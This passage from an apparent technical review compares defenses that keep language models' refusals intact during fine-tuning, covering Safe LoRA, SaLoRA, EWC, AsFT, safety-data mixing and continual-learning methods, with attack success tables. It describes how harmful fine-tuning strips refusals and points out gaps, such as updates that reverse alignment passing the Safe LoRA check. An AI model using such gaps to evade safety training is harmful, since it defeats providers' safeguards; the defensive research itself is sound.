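- For D = (1, −0.5)ᵀ, PD is (0.6, 0.8)ᵀ. The cosine is 0.2/1.118, or about 0.18, so Safe LoRA replaces D with (0.6, 0.8)ᵀ.

P changes the size of the update as well as its direction. A true projection of (1, −0.5)ᵀ onto the line through V gives (0.12, 0.16)ᵀ, which has length 0.2. Safe LoRA's result has length 1, five times as long, because P divides by the norm of V, while a true projection divides by the square of that norm. In a real layer, P scales the update along each of V's many directions according to how strongly alignment changed that direction.

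Hsu and colleagues also give an exact version, V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ, but prefer P because it takes 0.0086 seconds per layer to compute, compared with 2.17 for the exact version. If V is a square matrix with an inverse, the exact formula simplifies to the identity matrix and leaves every update unchanged. Hsu and colleagues nonetheless obtained a low harm score with it after training on harmful data (1.18 on a scale from 1 to 5, and 1.055 with P). Either their alignment matrices had no proper inverse or rounding errors affected the result. It is hard to credit the method's success to projection onto a "safety subspace" when much of that success may come from the rescaling.

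The cosine test also gives an update and its reverse the same score. In the two-weight example, the update D = (−3, −4)ᵀ is the reverse of V, so adding it to the aligned weights restores the unaligned ones. Its cosine with PD is 1, the highest possible, so Safe LoRA would keep it. Ordinary fine-tuning probably rarely moves straight back along V, but a user who knew about the defense might try to.

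V also captures more than safety, because the step from a base model to a chat model teaches instruction following and conversation too. The method treats all of these as worth preserving. Hsu and colleagues also tried replacing Meta's base model with an aligned model whose refusals they had removed by fine-tuning on a few harmful examples, and got almost the same results.

The threshold determines how many matrices are projected. On Llama-2-7b-Chat trained to summarise dialogues, a threshold of 0.35 projects 11% of the adapted matrices (7 of them), 0.5 projects 48%, and 0.8 projects all of them. Projecting more generally reduces summary quality. Llama-3-8B-Instruct needed about 35% of its matrices projected for a good balance between safety and quality. The researchers projected every matrix when they knew the training data was entirely harmful, but a provider may have to choose a threshold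 without knowing what the data contains.

### Projecting during training

In *SaLoRA*, Li, Si and colleagues (2025) took their safety directions from the model's activations. They trained a simple classifier on each layer of Llama-2-7b-Chat to distinguish harmful requests with safe answers from ordinary exchanges. After LoRA fine-tuning, the same classifiers' accuracy fell by more than 10% in each layer. They concluded that LoRA disturbs the features the model uses to recognise a harmful request, and designed SaLoRA to leave those features unchanged.

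The first step is to run about 300 harmful requests, paired with safe answers, through the aligned model. For each layer, SaLoRA collects the outputs WX_h, where W is the layer's weight matrix and X_h holds its inputs for these examples. A standard decomposition then finds the directions along which the outputs are largest. The top 32 form the columns of a matrix U_C, and the safety module is

C = I − U_C U_Cᵀ

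where I is the identity matrix. Multiplying by C deletes whatever part of a vector lies along the 32 safety directions. SaLoRA places C after the LoRA matrices, so the adapter adds CBAx to the layer's output instead of BAx. Training changes A and B as usual but never C.

Suppose a layer has two outputs and harmful requests activate only the first. SaLoRA's module deletes the adapter's first output and keeps the second. If the adapter would add (2, 3) to the layer's output, SaLoRA adds (0, 3).

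SaLoRA does nearly the opposite of Safe LoRA, which keeps the part of an update that lies along its safety directions. These are the directions in which alignment moved the weights, on the theory that moving further along them is harmless. SaLoRA's directions are features the model already uses to handle harmful requests, and its premise is that any change to them is dangerous.

The safety module makes training harder because it deletes part of what the adapter learns. To compensate, Li, Si and colleagues choose better starting values for A and B. SaLoRA derives them from the strongest components of the layer's existing weights, filtered through the directions that matter most for a sample of the user's data, instead of setting B to zero. The adapter therefore contributes something from the start, so SaLoRA subtracts that contribution from the frozen weights, which leaves the model as a whole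 unchanged when training begins.

SaLoRA needs its own starting values to be more accurate than plain LoRA. On a set of commonsense reasoning tasks, it did worse than plain LoRA when it used ordinary LoRA initialization. With its own initialization and a rank of 16, it averaged 62.9% accuracy, compared with 59.2% for LoRA, and its rate of harmful answers was 0.0%, compared with 7.8% for LoRA. The accuracy gain probably comes from the initialization, and plain LoRA with the same starting values might gain as much, though the researchers don't report testing this.

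For the main safety test, four models were trained on Alpaca for one pass, and Llama Guard 3 judged their answers to harmful requests. These are the results at rank 16.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | LoRA | Safe LoRA | SaLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | 0.0% | 23.7% | 15.7% | 3.5% |
| Llama-2-13b-Chat | 0.0% | 15.7% | 10.1% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.4% | 11.7% | 8.5% | 2.9% |
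| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 47.8% | 82.5% | 63.0% | 31.7% |

SaLoRA comes close to the original model's rate on the three Llama models, and on Mistral the fine-tuned model is safer than the original. The method adds little overhead. Preparing the safety module and the starting values takes 0.12 hours, compared with about three hours of training, though the adapter file is twice as large.

The researchers used 70% of the requests in the AdvBench dataset to build SaLoRA's safety module and the remaining 30% for testing, so the results may overstate how well SaLoRA handles requests of that type. When they added a jailbreak text to the requests, SaLoRA kept Llama-3.1 about as safe as it had been originally. They say the method needs no extra settings, but it does require choosing the number of protected directions, which they set to 32.

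Li, Si and colleagues did not test safety-data mixing, although they already had several hundred harmful requests paired with safe answers. Adding these to Alpaca and training with plain LoRA would have shown whether the safety module protects the model better than mixing in the data used to build it.

### Penalizing changes to individual weights

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) is older than any of these methods. Researchers at DeepMind published it in 2017 as a way for one neural network to learn several tasks in sequence without forgetting the earlier ones. They tested it on handwritten digits and Atari games, so their experiments contain no refusals and no mixing arm in the sense used here. Applied to safety, EWC treats refusal as the old task and the user's data as the new one. It adds a penalty for each weight θ_i to the training loss:

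L_task + Σ_i (λ/2) · F_i · (θ_i − θ_i,safe)²

Here θ_i,safe is the weight's value in the aligned model, λ sets the overall strength of the penalty, and F_i measures how much refusal depends on that weight. The larger F_i is, the more strongly the penalty pulls the weight back toward θ_i,safe. If F_i is near zero, fine-tuning can change the weight almost freely.

F_i is the weight's Fisher information. To estimate it, the provider takes a set of harmful requests with refusals and computes, for each one, how fast the log-probability of the refusal changes as θ_i changes. F_i is the average of the squares of these rates:

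F_i = average over safety examples of (∂ log p(refusal | request) / ∂θ_i)²

Squaring keeps rates of opposite sign from canceling out. Suppose there are two safety examples. One weight has rates of 2 and −2, so its F is 4. Another has rates of 0.1 and −0.1, so its F is 0.01. Both pairs average to zero before squaring, but the first weight has far more influence on the refusals. With λ = 1, moving the first weight by 0.1 adds 0.02 to the penalty, while moving the second by the same amount adds 0.00005, which is 400 times less.

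For small changes to the weights, the difference between the model's old and new distributions of answers is approximately half of Σ_i Σ_j F_ij · Δ_i · Δ_j, where Δ_i is the change in weight i and F_ij describes how weights i and j act together. A model with seven billion weights would need about 5 × 10¹⁹ values of F_ij, so EWC's formula keeps only the terms with i = j.

Dropping the other terms brings back the problem that Kim and colleagues found with freezing. Suppose again that refusal depends only on the sum of two weights, and that each has a Fisher value of 1. Raising both by 0.1 changes the sum by 0.2, so the penalty should be 0.02. Raising one and lowering the other by 0.1 leaves the sum unchanged, so the penalty should be zero. EWC's penalty is 0.01 in both cases, which is too small for the harmful change and too large for the harmless one.

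The penalty is also an approximation around the aligned model's weights, so it becomes less accurate the further training moves from them. If the model already refuses a request with near certainty, the log-probability of that refusal has almost no slope, so the Fisher values are tiny and λ has to be very large to have any effect. The provider must also store the old value and the Fisher value for every weight that can change, which is two extra numbers per weight in full fine-tuning. Researchers only later compared EWC with safety-data mixing as a defense for refusal.

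### Penalizing directions

AsFT uses the same alignment matrix as Safe LoRA but applies it during training. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, split each update D into a part along the alignment directions and a part at right angles to them, then penalize only the second part:

L_task + λ · ‖(I − C_aligned) D‖²

C_aligned is the exact projection onto the alignment directions. With V = (3, 4)ᵀ and λ = 1, the update (1, 0)ᵀ has a perpendicular part of (0.64, −0.48)ᵀ and a penalty of 0.64. The update (1, −0.5)ᵀ has a perpendicular part of (0.88, −0.66)ᵀ and a penalty of 1.21. An update along V has no penalty. AsFT applies the penalty at every step, so training can search for a solution that does the task and keeps the penalty low. Safe LoRA edits layers one at a time after training, which Yang and colleagues believe makes the layers less consistent with each other and reduces accuracy.

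The paper supports this idea by measuring how far the weights can move before the model becomes unsafe. In Llama-2, they could move 0.129 along the alignment direction but only 0.0099 along a direction obtained from harmful fine-tuning, a ratio of 13. The ratio was about 44 for Qwen-2 and 67 for Gemma-2. The paper calls the safe region a "narrow safety basin" because it is long in the alignment direction and thin in the harmful one.

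Yang and colleagues also measured the cosine similarity between the alignment direction and harmful updates of different sizes. It averaged 0.0006, compared with 0.0085 for random directions. They interpret this as evidence that harmful updates are unusually perpendicular to alignment. But both numbers are close to zero, and their table omits the most important comparison, with updates from harmless data. If those updates are also almost perpendicular to the alignment direction, the penalty restricts learning the user's task as much as it restricts harmful training.

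Their ablation doesn't settle this. They penalized movement along the alignment direction instead of perpendicular to it, and harmful answers stayed common at every penalty strength. If nearly all of an update is perpendicular to the alignment direction, this result is expected whatever that direction means for safety, because penalizing the perpendicular part limits almost the whole update and penalizing the parallel part limits almost nothing. A simple penalty on the size of the update, with no reference to alignment, would have been the informative control.

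AsFT also has two of Safe LoRA's mathematical problems. It does not penalize an update that exactly reverses alignment. If V is square and invertible, the perpendicular part of any update is zero, so the penalty as written has an effect only if V is effectively low-rank or the computation is approximate.

The method is fairly easy to tune, since values of λ between 0.1 and 10 reduced harmful answers while accuracy stayed stable, and accuracy fell only above 10. When no unaligned checkpoint is available, Yang and colleagues estimate the harmful direction from harmful data and steer training away from it. In tests on news classification with different amounts of data, this variant averaged 9.0% harmful answers, compared with 14.8% for plain fine-tuning and 3.2% for standard AsFT.

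### Mixing arms in the original papers

Of the four papers that introduced SPPFT, Safe LoRA, SaLoRA and AsFT, two included a mixing arm. In both, the arm was very small.

Hsu and colleagues mixed 10 safety examples from the Bianchi dataset into the user's data, whatever its size. They set that number at 10% of the 100 examples in PureBad, their harmful dataset. The table gives their ASR for Llama-2-7b-Chat.

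| Fine-tuning data | Safety examples as a share of the mixture | Plain fine-tuning | Mixing | Safe LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 9% | 95.8% | 1.2% | 3.0% |
| 1,000 dialogue summaries and 100 harmful examples | 0.9% | 45.5% | 10.3% | 8.8% |
| About 50,000 Alpaca examples | 0.02% | 86.7% | 80.0% | 6.7% |

Mixing worked about as well as Safe LoRA in the first two rows and failed only in the third, where the share of safety data was tiny. Hsu and colleagues correctly conclude that mixing needs enough safety data, but this drawback is easy to fix. They cite Bianchi's finding that 3% safety data is enough to improve safety, which for Alpaca is about 1,500 examples. Pham and colleagues needed only a few hundred safety examples to protect a model trained on 20,000 Alpaca examples.

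The Alpaca figures also overstate the harm, because Hsu and colleagues count any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack. GPT-4 gave the answers of the model fine-tuned without a defense an average harm score of only 2.25 out of 5, so many of the attacks counted as successful probably produced nothing dangerous. Safe LoRA also did much better than mixing on this score (1.09 versus 2.04).

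On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, mixing had a lower ASR than Safe LoRA, at 3.6% versus 6.4% after training on the harmful examples and 8.5% versus 10.3% after training on the dialogue summaries with harmful examples. The quality of the summaries was almost identical. On Llama-2, after training on harmful examples, Safe LoRA scored 6.34 out of 10 on general conversation, compared with 5.74 for mixing and 6.31 for the original model. With every matrix projected, the model was nearly indistinguishable from the one before fine-tuning, which suggests that the projection had removed most of the update. That does no harm when all the training data are harmful, but a user with a real task would lose what the model had learned.

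Yang and colleagues included safety-data mixing in most of their experiments. The first version of their paper, *AsFT* (2025), sets the number of safety examples at 10% of the harmful data. A standard run has 1,000 examples, 100 of them harmful, so this probably means 10 safety examples, or 1% of the mixture. The next table gives the share of harmful answers from four models after fine-tuning on news classification.

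| Model | Plain fine-tuning | Mixing | Safe LoRA | AsFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | 17.6% | 16.8% | 5.6% | 4.0% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 73.6% | 18.8% | 26.4% | 15.2% |
| Qwen-2-7B-Instruct | 49.2% | 7.2% | 8.4% | 5.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B-It | 32.0% | 7.6% | 8.4% | 6.0% |

AsFT was the safest method on all four models. Mixing was safer than Safe LoRA on three of them, and on those three its rate of harmful answers was within four percentage points of AsFT's. The gap was large on Llama-2, the model Yang and colleagues used for most of their other experiments. There, mixing averaged 16.2% harmful answers across harmful fractions from 0 to 0.2, compared with 4.1% for AsFT. Both had a task accuracy of about 84%, compared with 81% for Safe LoRA.

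Mixing did better on Llama-2 when the task changed. On grade-school mathematics, plain fine-tuning gave 56.0% harmful answers, Safe LoRA 36.0%, mixing 17.6% and AsFT 14.4%. Compared with plain fine-tuning, mixing lowered accuracy from 23.8% to 19.3% on this task and from 49.8% to 42.7% on open-ended instructions. Ten refusals among a thousand examples should hardly cause such drops, so either the runs vary a good deal or there were actually more than ten safety examples.

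Yang and colleagues tested different numbers of projected matrices for Safe LoRA and chose 40 as the best balance of safety and accuracy, but they describe no similar search over the number of safety examples for mixing. When they varied the learning rate, mixing kept harmful answers low only within a narrow range, while AsFT worked across a wider one. Mixing's sensitivity to the learning rate may come from the small amount of safety data, about ten refusals against a hundred harmful examples, rather than from mixing itself. Neither they nor Hsu and colleagues measured over-refusal, the side effect most likely to increase with more safety examples.

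## What theory predicts for the two strategies

The mixing arms in the original papers were too small to show which approach works better, but two theoretical papers suggest what a fairer comparison should find. *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) analyzes both strategies in one framework and bounds how much safety and task performance each can lose. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studies how ordinary fine-tuning drifts into directions that damage safety, which matters for any defense that chooses its protected directions before training.

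### Two gaps

Chen and colleagues measure both safety and capability by training loss. The safety gap, G_s, is the model's average loss on the data that originally aligned it, minus the lowest loss any model could reach on that data. The capability gap, G_f, is the same quantity for the user's task. Suppose the alignment data pair a request with one particular refusal. The gap for that request is 0.01 if the model gives that refusal with probability 0.99, and 0.69 if the probability is 0.5.

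In Case I, the provider adds a safety loss and minimises L_task + λ · L_safe. This is the mixing objective, and Fang and colleagues apply the bound to mixing this way. Providers rarely have the original alignment data, so they compute L_safe on substitute safety data. In Case II, the provider uses no safety data and minimises L_task while keeping the weights within a distance ε of the aligned model.

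### What bounds the gaps under mixing

In Case I, the safety gap satisfies

G_s = O(1/λ) + O(mismatch in requests) + O(mismatch in answers)

The mismatch terms measure how much the substitute requests and answers differ from the original ones, and they are zero if the two datasets have the same distribution.

The 1/λ term arises because training minimises the whole sum, so any extra safety loss, multiplied by λ, cannot exceed the reduction in task loss that it allows. If fitting the safety data perfectly would raise task loss by 0.02 over the best possible model, then with λ = 0.1 the extra safety loss is at most 0.02/0.1 = 0.2. Doubling the number of safety examples halves this limit but does not change the mismatch terms. That fits the BeaverTails results, where answers that were not refusals made Llama 3 more harmful than plain fine-tuning did.

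The bound gives the direction of these effects but not their size. In the proof, the 1/λ term is 2C/λ, where C is the largest loss any answer can have. The safety gap cannot exceed C, so this term is informative only if λ is above 2, or more than two safety examples for every task example. A mixture with 10% safety data has a λ of about 0.11.

For the user's task, the bound is

G_f ≤ λ · Σ D(x) · KL(safety answer to x ‖ task answer to x)

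The sum runs over requests x that occur in both datasets, D(x) is x's share of the safety data, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions of answers differ. If λ is 0.1 and 5% of the safety requests also occur in the task data, each with a divergence of 4, the limit is 0.1 × 0.05 × 4 = 0.02. If the datasets share no requests, the limit is zero and mixing does not reduce task performance.

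*Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025) proposes a related hypothesis, that safety fails more easily when the user's data resemble the data used for alignment. Resemblance does not always reduce safety, since rewriting refusals in the format of the user's data made mixing much safer. The bound penalises only requests that have different answers in the two datasets.

### Doubtful assumptions about mixing

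Chen and colleagues assume that the log-probability of any answer has an upper limit, which is always true because no probability exceeds 1. Their proof instead needs a lower limit, so that no answer becomes almost impossible. Such a limit is plausible, but it becomes weaker as answers get longer.

A more serious assumption, needed to prove the capability bound, is that a single model can give the task's answers to task requests and the safety answers to all others. A low-rank adapter may be unable to do both. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, show that even full fine-tuning can run out of capacity. They fine-tuned two small models on Spanish while penalising changes in the models' predictions on text the models had generated. The model pretrained on only 20 tokens per weight learned Spanish without getting worse at English, but the one pretrained on 17,000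 could improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English.

The same researchers found that mismatched data can be worse than none. They taught Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct a hardware description language and tried to preserve the model's general knowledge by mixing in another model's pretraining text. Training on that text in the usual way caused more forgetting than fine-tuning without it. Penalising changes in the model's predictions on the same text nearly eliminated forgetting. These results agree with the mismatch terms, although the tests covered science and general knowledge, not refusal.

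Neither gap accounts for over-refusal. Models generalise from one request to similar ones, so a model that refuses harmful requests can also refuse harmless ones that appear in neither dataset.

### What bounds the gaps under a weight constraint

In Case II, the safety gap satisfies

G_s(fine-tuned) ≤ G_s(aligned) + L_s · ε

Here L_s is the steepest rate at which the safety loss can change anywhere within the allowed distance. The bound does little more than restate the assumption that such a rate exists, so its usefulness depends on how large L_s is. Measurements at the aligned model's own weights may be a poor guide to L_s. Guo and colleagues found that alignment training reduced the curvature of the refusal loss about a hundredfold in most layers. Fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples then increased the curvature 11.2 times in part of the last layer, while fine-tuning on science questions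 increased it 1.2 times. The safety loss can therefore look flat at the aligned model and become steep nearby.

For the user's task, Chen and colleagues prove

G_f(fine-tuned) ≤ G_f(aligned) − ‖g‖² / (2 · L_f)

where g is the gradient of the task loss at the aligned model, and L_f limits how quickly that gradient changes. Oddly, ε is missing. The proof takes a step of length ‖g‖/L_f, which must fit within the allowed distance. If it does not, the same argument guarantees an improvement of only ε · ‖g‖ − L_f · ε²/2. With ‖g‖ = 2 and L_f = 4, the full step has length 0.5 and improves the task loss by at least 0.5. With ε = 0.1, the guaranteed improvement falls to 0.18. A tight limit therefore protects safety and holds back learning at the same time.

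Case II limits the total distance the parameters can move, which is cruder than most of the protection methods. SaLoRA, for example, blocks movement in some directions and leaves the rest free. The resulting loss in task performance should depend on how much of the task gradient lies in the blocked directions, and could be zero if none does.

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, give a reason to expect parameter protection to reduce task accuracy. They studied five Llama and Qwen models and identified the main directions in which alignment had moved the weights. When they kept only the part of a mathematics update along these directions, the models did better at mathematics than when they kept an equally large part along random directions. With an update from harmful data, the same procedure led to more harmful answers. They then trained on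 a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful examples and removed the part of the update along the alignment directions. Accuracy fell faster than when they removed random directions, while harmfulness fell at a similar rate. Any training seems to have the most effect along the alignment directions, which also weakens the case for Safe LoRA and AsFT, since both treat movement along them as safe.

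### Chen and colleagues' experiments

The experiments agree with the theory but do not test refusal. Chen and colleagues trained the base model Llama-2-7B on Orca, a collection of general instructions with answers by GPT-4. They treated this training as alignment, so their "safety gap" is the loss on ordinary instructions.

The experiments varied λ from 0.1 to 0.9, equivalent to mixtures with 9% to 47% safety data. Alpaca requests answered by GPT-4 preserved the original training better than the same requests answered by an older OpenAI model, as the mismatch terms predict. Fine-tuning on code edits, which share few requests with Orca, gave the smallest capability gap. The weight constraint could reach a small safety gap, but it left a larger capability gap than adding a safety loss did. The experiments did not test whether this advantage carries over from instruction following to refusal.

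### How curvature bends training towards unsafe directions

Parameter protection draws support from a simple geometric argument. If safety depends on a few directions among billions, an update for an unrelated task should hardly touch them. A random update to seven billion weights would put about one billionth of its squared length into any eight chosen directions. But fine-tuning updates are not random, and Springer and colleagues argue that they can turn towards the sensitive directions as training proceeds. They give three conditions for this:

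- The safety loss curves sharply along a few directions and is nearly flat along the rest.
- The task gradient at the start has almost no component in the sensitive directions.
- The curvature of the task loss turns later gradients towards those directions.

Suppose a model has two weights, a and s, which both start at 0. Let the task loss be −a + a·s and the safety loss 50·s². At the start, a is 0, so changing s doesn't affect the task loss, and training only raises a. Once a is positive, lowering s also reduces the task loss, so s begins to fall. After a short time t, a is about t and s is about −t²/2. The safety loss is then about 50 · (t²/2)², or 12.5·t⁴, so doubling the training time multiplies it by about 16.

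In general, the weights after time t (roughly the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps) have moved by

−t · g + (t²/2) · H·g + smaller terms

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the task loss. The t · g part has almost no component in the sensitive directions, but H·g can have a large one. Movement into these directions therefore grows as t², and the safety loss, which depends on the square of that movement, grows as t⁴. This would explain why refusal sometimes seems to hold for a while and then collapse.

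The proof of the fourth-power law has a gap. It subtracts an error term that can grow as t³, which is larger than t⁴ when t is small, so the guarantee can be empty in the early phase it is meant to describe. The law also assumes that the aligned model already gives ideal answers, though an appendix relaxes this.

The experiments support only part of the theory. Using 100 safe answers from BeaverTails, Springer and colleagues confirmed that sensitivity is concentrated in a few directions. They also fine-tuned two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B, on seven datasets and scored how far each final update extended into the sensitive directions. With full fine-tuning, the score mostly separated datasets that damaged safety from those that did not, but with LoRA it showed no clear relationship to safety damage. They did not measure the curvature term or track safety loss over time, so the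 fourth-power growth is untested. Fine-tuning also does not always damage safety. LoRA training on dialogue summaries or mathematics left Llama-3.2's harm score at 1.10 out of 5, compared with 1.11 before.

### Fixed projections and mixing

Springer and colleagues conclude that projecting updates away from sensitive directions protects only temporarily unless the projection is updated during training. But their theorem describes training without projection. In the two-weight example, a defense that blocks changes to s at every step prevents all the damage, even if the gradient changes direction. SaLoRA blocks its chosen directions at every step.

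The drift threatens defenses that check only the starting gradient, such as choosing training examples that do not conflict with safety. Guo and colleagues tested this defense on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with full fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on the 100 Alpaca examples with the least conflict raised the model's attack success rate from 6.2% to 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for random examples.

A projection applied at every step can still fail if the sensitive directions change, as Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*. As with frozen layers, training elsewhere in the model can change the inputs that a protected layer receives, and a projection computed from the aligned model's inputs may not cover the new ones. For a given set of harmful requests, the inputs would stay the same if every layer kept its outputs exactly the same, but real methods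 protect only some directions in some layers, and only for the requests used to find them.

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *SafeAnchor*, measured how much an outdated projection matters. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on medicine, law and code in turn, and scored safety as the average of refusal, truthfulness and lack of bias. Plain LoRA lowered the score from 91.4 to 43.6. Their method kept it at 85.2 when it re-estimated the sensitive directions after each task, and at 80.1 when it did not. The outdated estimate therefore lowered the score by about five points, far less than having no defense did. Both versions also penalised changes in the model's answers to safety prompts, which may have hidden some of the damage from the outdated estimate.

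Mixing does not rely on an estimate that can become outdated, because every batch with refusals gives a safety gradient at the current weights. In the two-weight example, mixing with λ = 0.1 pulls s back towards 0, more strongly the further s moves away. By t = 1, s has reached −0.54 under plain training but only −0.09 with mixing. The remaining shift shrinks as λ grows, in line with Chen and colleagues' 1/λ term. Springer and colleagues tested neither mixing nor projection, so this prediction is an inference from their model. It applies only to harmful requests that resemble the safety examples.

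### Predictions

Mixing should do better than parameter protection when the refusal examples are clean, the user's task looks nothing like a harmful request, and the model has enough capacity to learn both. Its advantage should grow with longer training and with successive tasks, because a protection constraint computed at the start becomes outdated.

A weight constraint should do better when the provider has no reliable safety data, or when the task needs only a small change to the weights. It should also do better when users upload harmful examples, because mixing then trains the model on opposite answers to similar requests. A model fitted perfectly to 100 compliant answers and 10 refusals of the same request would refuse only 9% of the time. But with the same numbers of examples, mixing held Llama-2's attack success rate to 1.2% in the original Safe LoRA experiments. An aligned model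 already refuses harmful requests before fine-tuning, and training stops well short of a perfect fit, so this prediction may hold only when harmful examples are far more numerous.

The two strategies should also have different drawbacks. With λ = 0.1, mixing adds 10% to the number of training steps if the provider keeps all the user's data. Marek and colleagues found that mixing in old data let small models train at a higher learning rate without much forgetting, so they reached the same task loss sooner. That could offset the extra steps. Task accuracy should barely change, but over-refusal may rise above the aligned model's level because the model can learn new refusals from the safety data.

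A weight constraint should leave over-refusal near the aligned model's level but lower task accuracy. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that Safe LoRA lowered the accuracy of both their Llama models on all four tasks. In the SafeAnchor experiments, strict projection reduced the average task score from 62.7 to 58.3. Relaxing the projection in layers that mattered less for safety raised the score to 60.8 without reducing safety.

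## One task at a time: seven defenses against plain fine-tuning

The theory predicts that mixing does better on harmless data and that a weight constraint may do better when users upload harmful examples. Alssum and colleagues tested both situations in *Unforgotten Safety*, using one starting model and one training recipe. They treat the loss of refusal as forgetting, so most of their defenses come from continual learning, the study of how networks can learn new tasks without losing old ones. They also tested SafeInstr, Safe LoRA and Lisa, a hybrid method designed for language-model safety.

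### The shared setup

The researchers did the safety alignment themselves, using 10,000 examples from WildJailbreak, a public safety dataset. Half pair a harmful request with a detailed refusal, and half pair a harmless but dangerous-looking request with a proper answer. The researchers used Llama-2-7B as the main model and checked the results on the mathematics task with Mistral-7B and Gemma-2B.

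The user's data are 5,000 grade-school mathematics problems, 5,000 film-review sentences to label as positive or negative, or 10,000 Python programming tasks. Methods that use safety examples get one for every 20 task examples (250 each for mathematics and sentiment, 500 for code). Every run uses rank-8 LoRA, a batch size of 5, three passes through the data and the same learning rate. In the runs with harmful data, harmful requests with compliant answers, taken from BeaverTails, replace 10% of the user's examples.

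Alssum and colleagues average ASR over three sets of harmful requests, with Llama Guard 3 as judge. They measure accuracy on 500 mathematics problems, 1,000 review sentences and the 164 programming problems of HumanEval.

This setup favours methods that use safety examples. The model is aligned on WildJailbreak, and the safety examples used during fine-tuning also come from WildJailbreak, so there is almost none of the mismatch that loosens Chen and colleagues' bound. A provider that fine-tunes Meta's chat models would have safety examples that match the original alignment data less closely.

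### Lisa, A-GEM, DER and LwF

| Method | Safety examples during fine-tuning | What it holds in place |
|---|---|---|
| SafeInstr (mixing) | Yes | Nothing |
| Safe LoRA | No | The direction of the finished update |
| EWC | Only to set the penalty | Individual weights |
| Lisa | Yes | Distance from recent weights |
| A-GEM | Yes | The direction of each training step |
| DER | Yes | The model's outputs on the safety examples |
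| LwF | No | The model's internal states on the user's data |

Lisa alternates between safety data and user data instead of shuffling them together. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Lisa*, first tried alternation alone, in cycles of 1,000 steps. When 900 steps of each cycle used safety data, 37.3% of answers to harmful requests were harmful. With 100 steps the figure was 48.4%, close to the 51.6% of plain fine-tuning. The weights drifted a long way during each block of task training, and a short block of safety training could not bring them back. Lisa therefore adds a pull toward the weights at the last switch, w_t:

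L + (ρ/2) · ‖w − w_t‖²

L is the loss on whichever dataset is in use, and ρ sets the strength of the pull. If the task loss falls by 1 for each unit a weight moves, the pull stops that weight after a distance of 1/ρ. The reference point moves at every switch, so over many cycles the weights can still move far from their starting values. EWC, by contrast, ties the model to the original aligned weights throughout.

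A-GEM uses safety examples only to check each training step. Chaudhry, Ranzato and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM*, developed it for image classifiers that learn a stream of tasks. At every step it computes the task gradient g and the gradient g_ref of the loss on a random batch of stored examples. If gᵀg_ref is zero or more, the step should not raise the loss on the stored examples, and training proceeds as usual. If it is negative, A-GEM replaces g with

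g − (gᵀg_ref / g_refᵀg_ref) · g_ref

If g = (1, −2) and g_ref = (1, 1), their dot product is −1, so they conflict, and A-GEM replaces g with (1.5, −1.5), which is at right angles to g_ref. This keeps the step from damaging refusal, as measured on the reference batch, but does not repair earlier damage. A-GEM recomputes g_ref at every step, so the protected direction stays current.

DER, short for dark experience replay, does train on the safety examples but with a different target. A logit is the raw score a model gives a candidate next token before it converts the scores into probabilities. DER stores the aligned model's logits z for each safety example and adds a penalty for moving away from them:

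L_task + α · average of ‖z − h(x)‖²

where h(x) is the current model's logits and α sets the strength. Suppose that for the first word of an answer the aligned model gives "Sorry" a logit of 3 and "Sure" a logit of 1, which makes "Sorry" 88% likely. If fine-tuning moves both to 2, the words become equally likely and DER's penalty is 1² + 1² = 2. Once the logits return to 3 and 1, the penalty is zero. Mixing would still have a loss of 0.13 at that point and would keep pushing "Sorry" towards certainty. DER should therefore cause less new over-refusal than mixing, but it also preserves any harmful compliance the aligned model already had.

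Buzzega, Boschini and colleagues introduced DER for image classification in *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning* (2020). DER stores logits from many points during training, while Alssum and colleagues use only those of the aligned model. Buzzega and colleagues also found that simple replay, the continual-learning term for mixing in old examples, beat more elaborate methods of the time and outperformed penalties on weight changes by a wide margin.

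Learning without forgetting (LwF) needs no safety data. Li and Hoiem (2016), in *Learning without Forgetting*, recorded an old image classifier's outputs on the new task's images, then trained the network to learn the new labels while reproducing those outputs. Alssum and colleagues instead train the model to reproduce the aligned model's hidden states, the vectors that pass between its layers, on the user's examples. Li and Hoiem warned that new data may sample the old task poorly, and arithmetic is a very poor sample of harmful requests. When the user's examples are arithmetic, LwF can protect refusal only to the extent that refusal and arithmetic share internal mechanisms.

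### Harmless user data

| Method | Math: ASR | Math: accuracy | Sentiment: ASR | Sentiment: accuracy | Code: ASR | Code: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 66.0% | 24.8% | 6.2% | 95.4% | 46.4% | 20.7% |
| EWC | 44.8% | 23.8% | 1.6% | 92.2% | 8.7% | 8.5% |
| A-GEM | 0.9% | 22.6% | 1.6% | 95.4% | 0.4% | 20.7% |
| DER | 0.5% | 22.0% | 0.7% | 94.4% | 0.5% | 18.9% |
| LwF | 2.7% | 20.4% | 2.1% | 94.5% | 4.3% | 18.9% |

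Plain fine-tuning on mathematics did far more damage here than in Heimann and Jacob's experiment with Llama-3.2-3B. The likely reason is that the model here was aligned in a single run on 10,000 examples, and that alignment is probably easier to undo than a commercial developer's. The 66.0% is therefore a poor guide to what a user of a commercial chat model should expect.

DER and A-GEM kept the ASR below 2% on every task. Their accuracy losses are mostly too small to interpret. A score near 22% on 500 problems has a standard error of almost two points, and DER's loss on code is three problems out of 164. Alssum and colleagues also tried Refresh Learning, another method that stores safety examples, and MagMax, which merges models after training. Refresh Learning reached an ASR of 0.2% or less on all three tasks but lowered accuracy on sentiment by eight points. MagMax left the ASR at 16.0%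 on mathematics and 9.3% on code.

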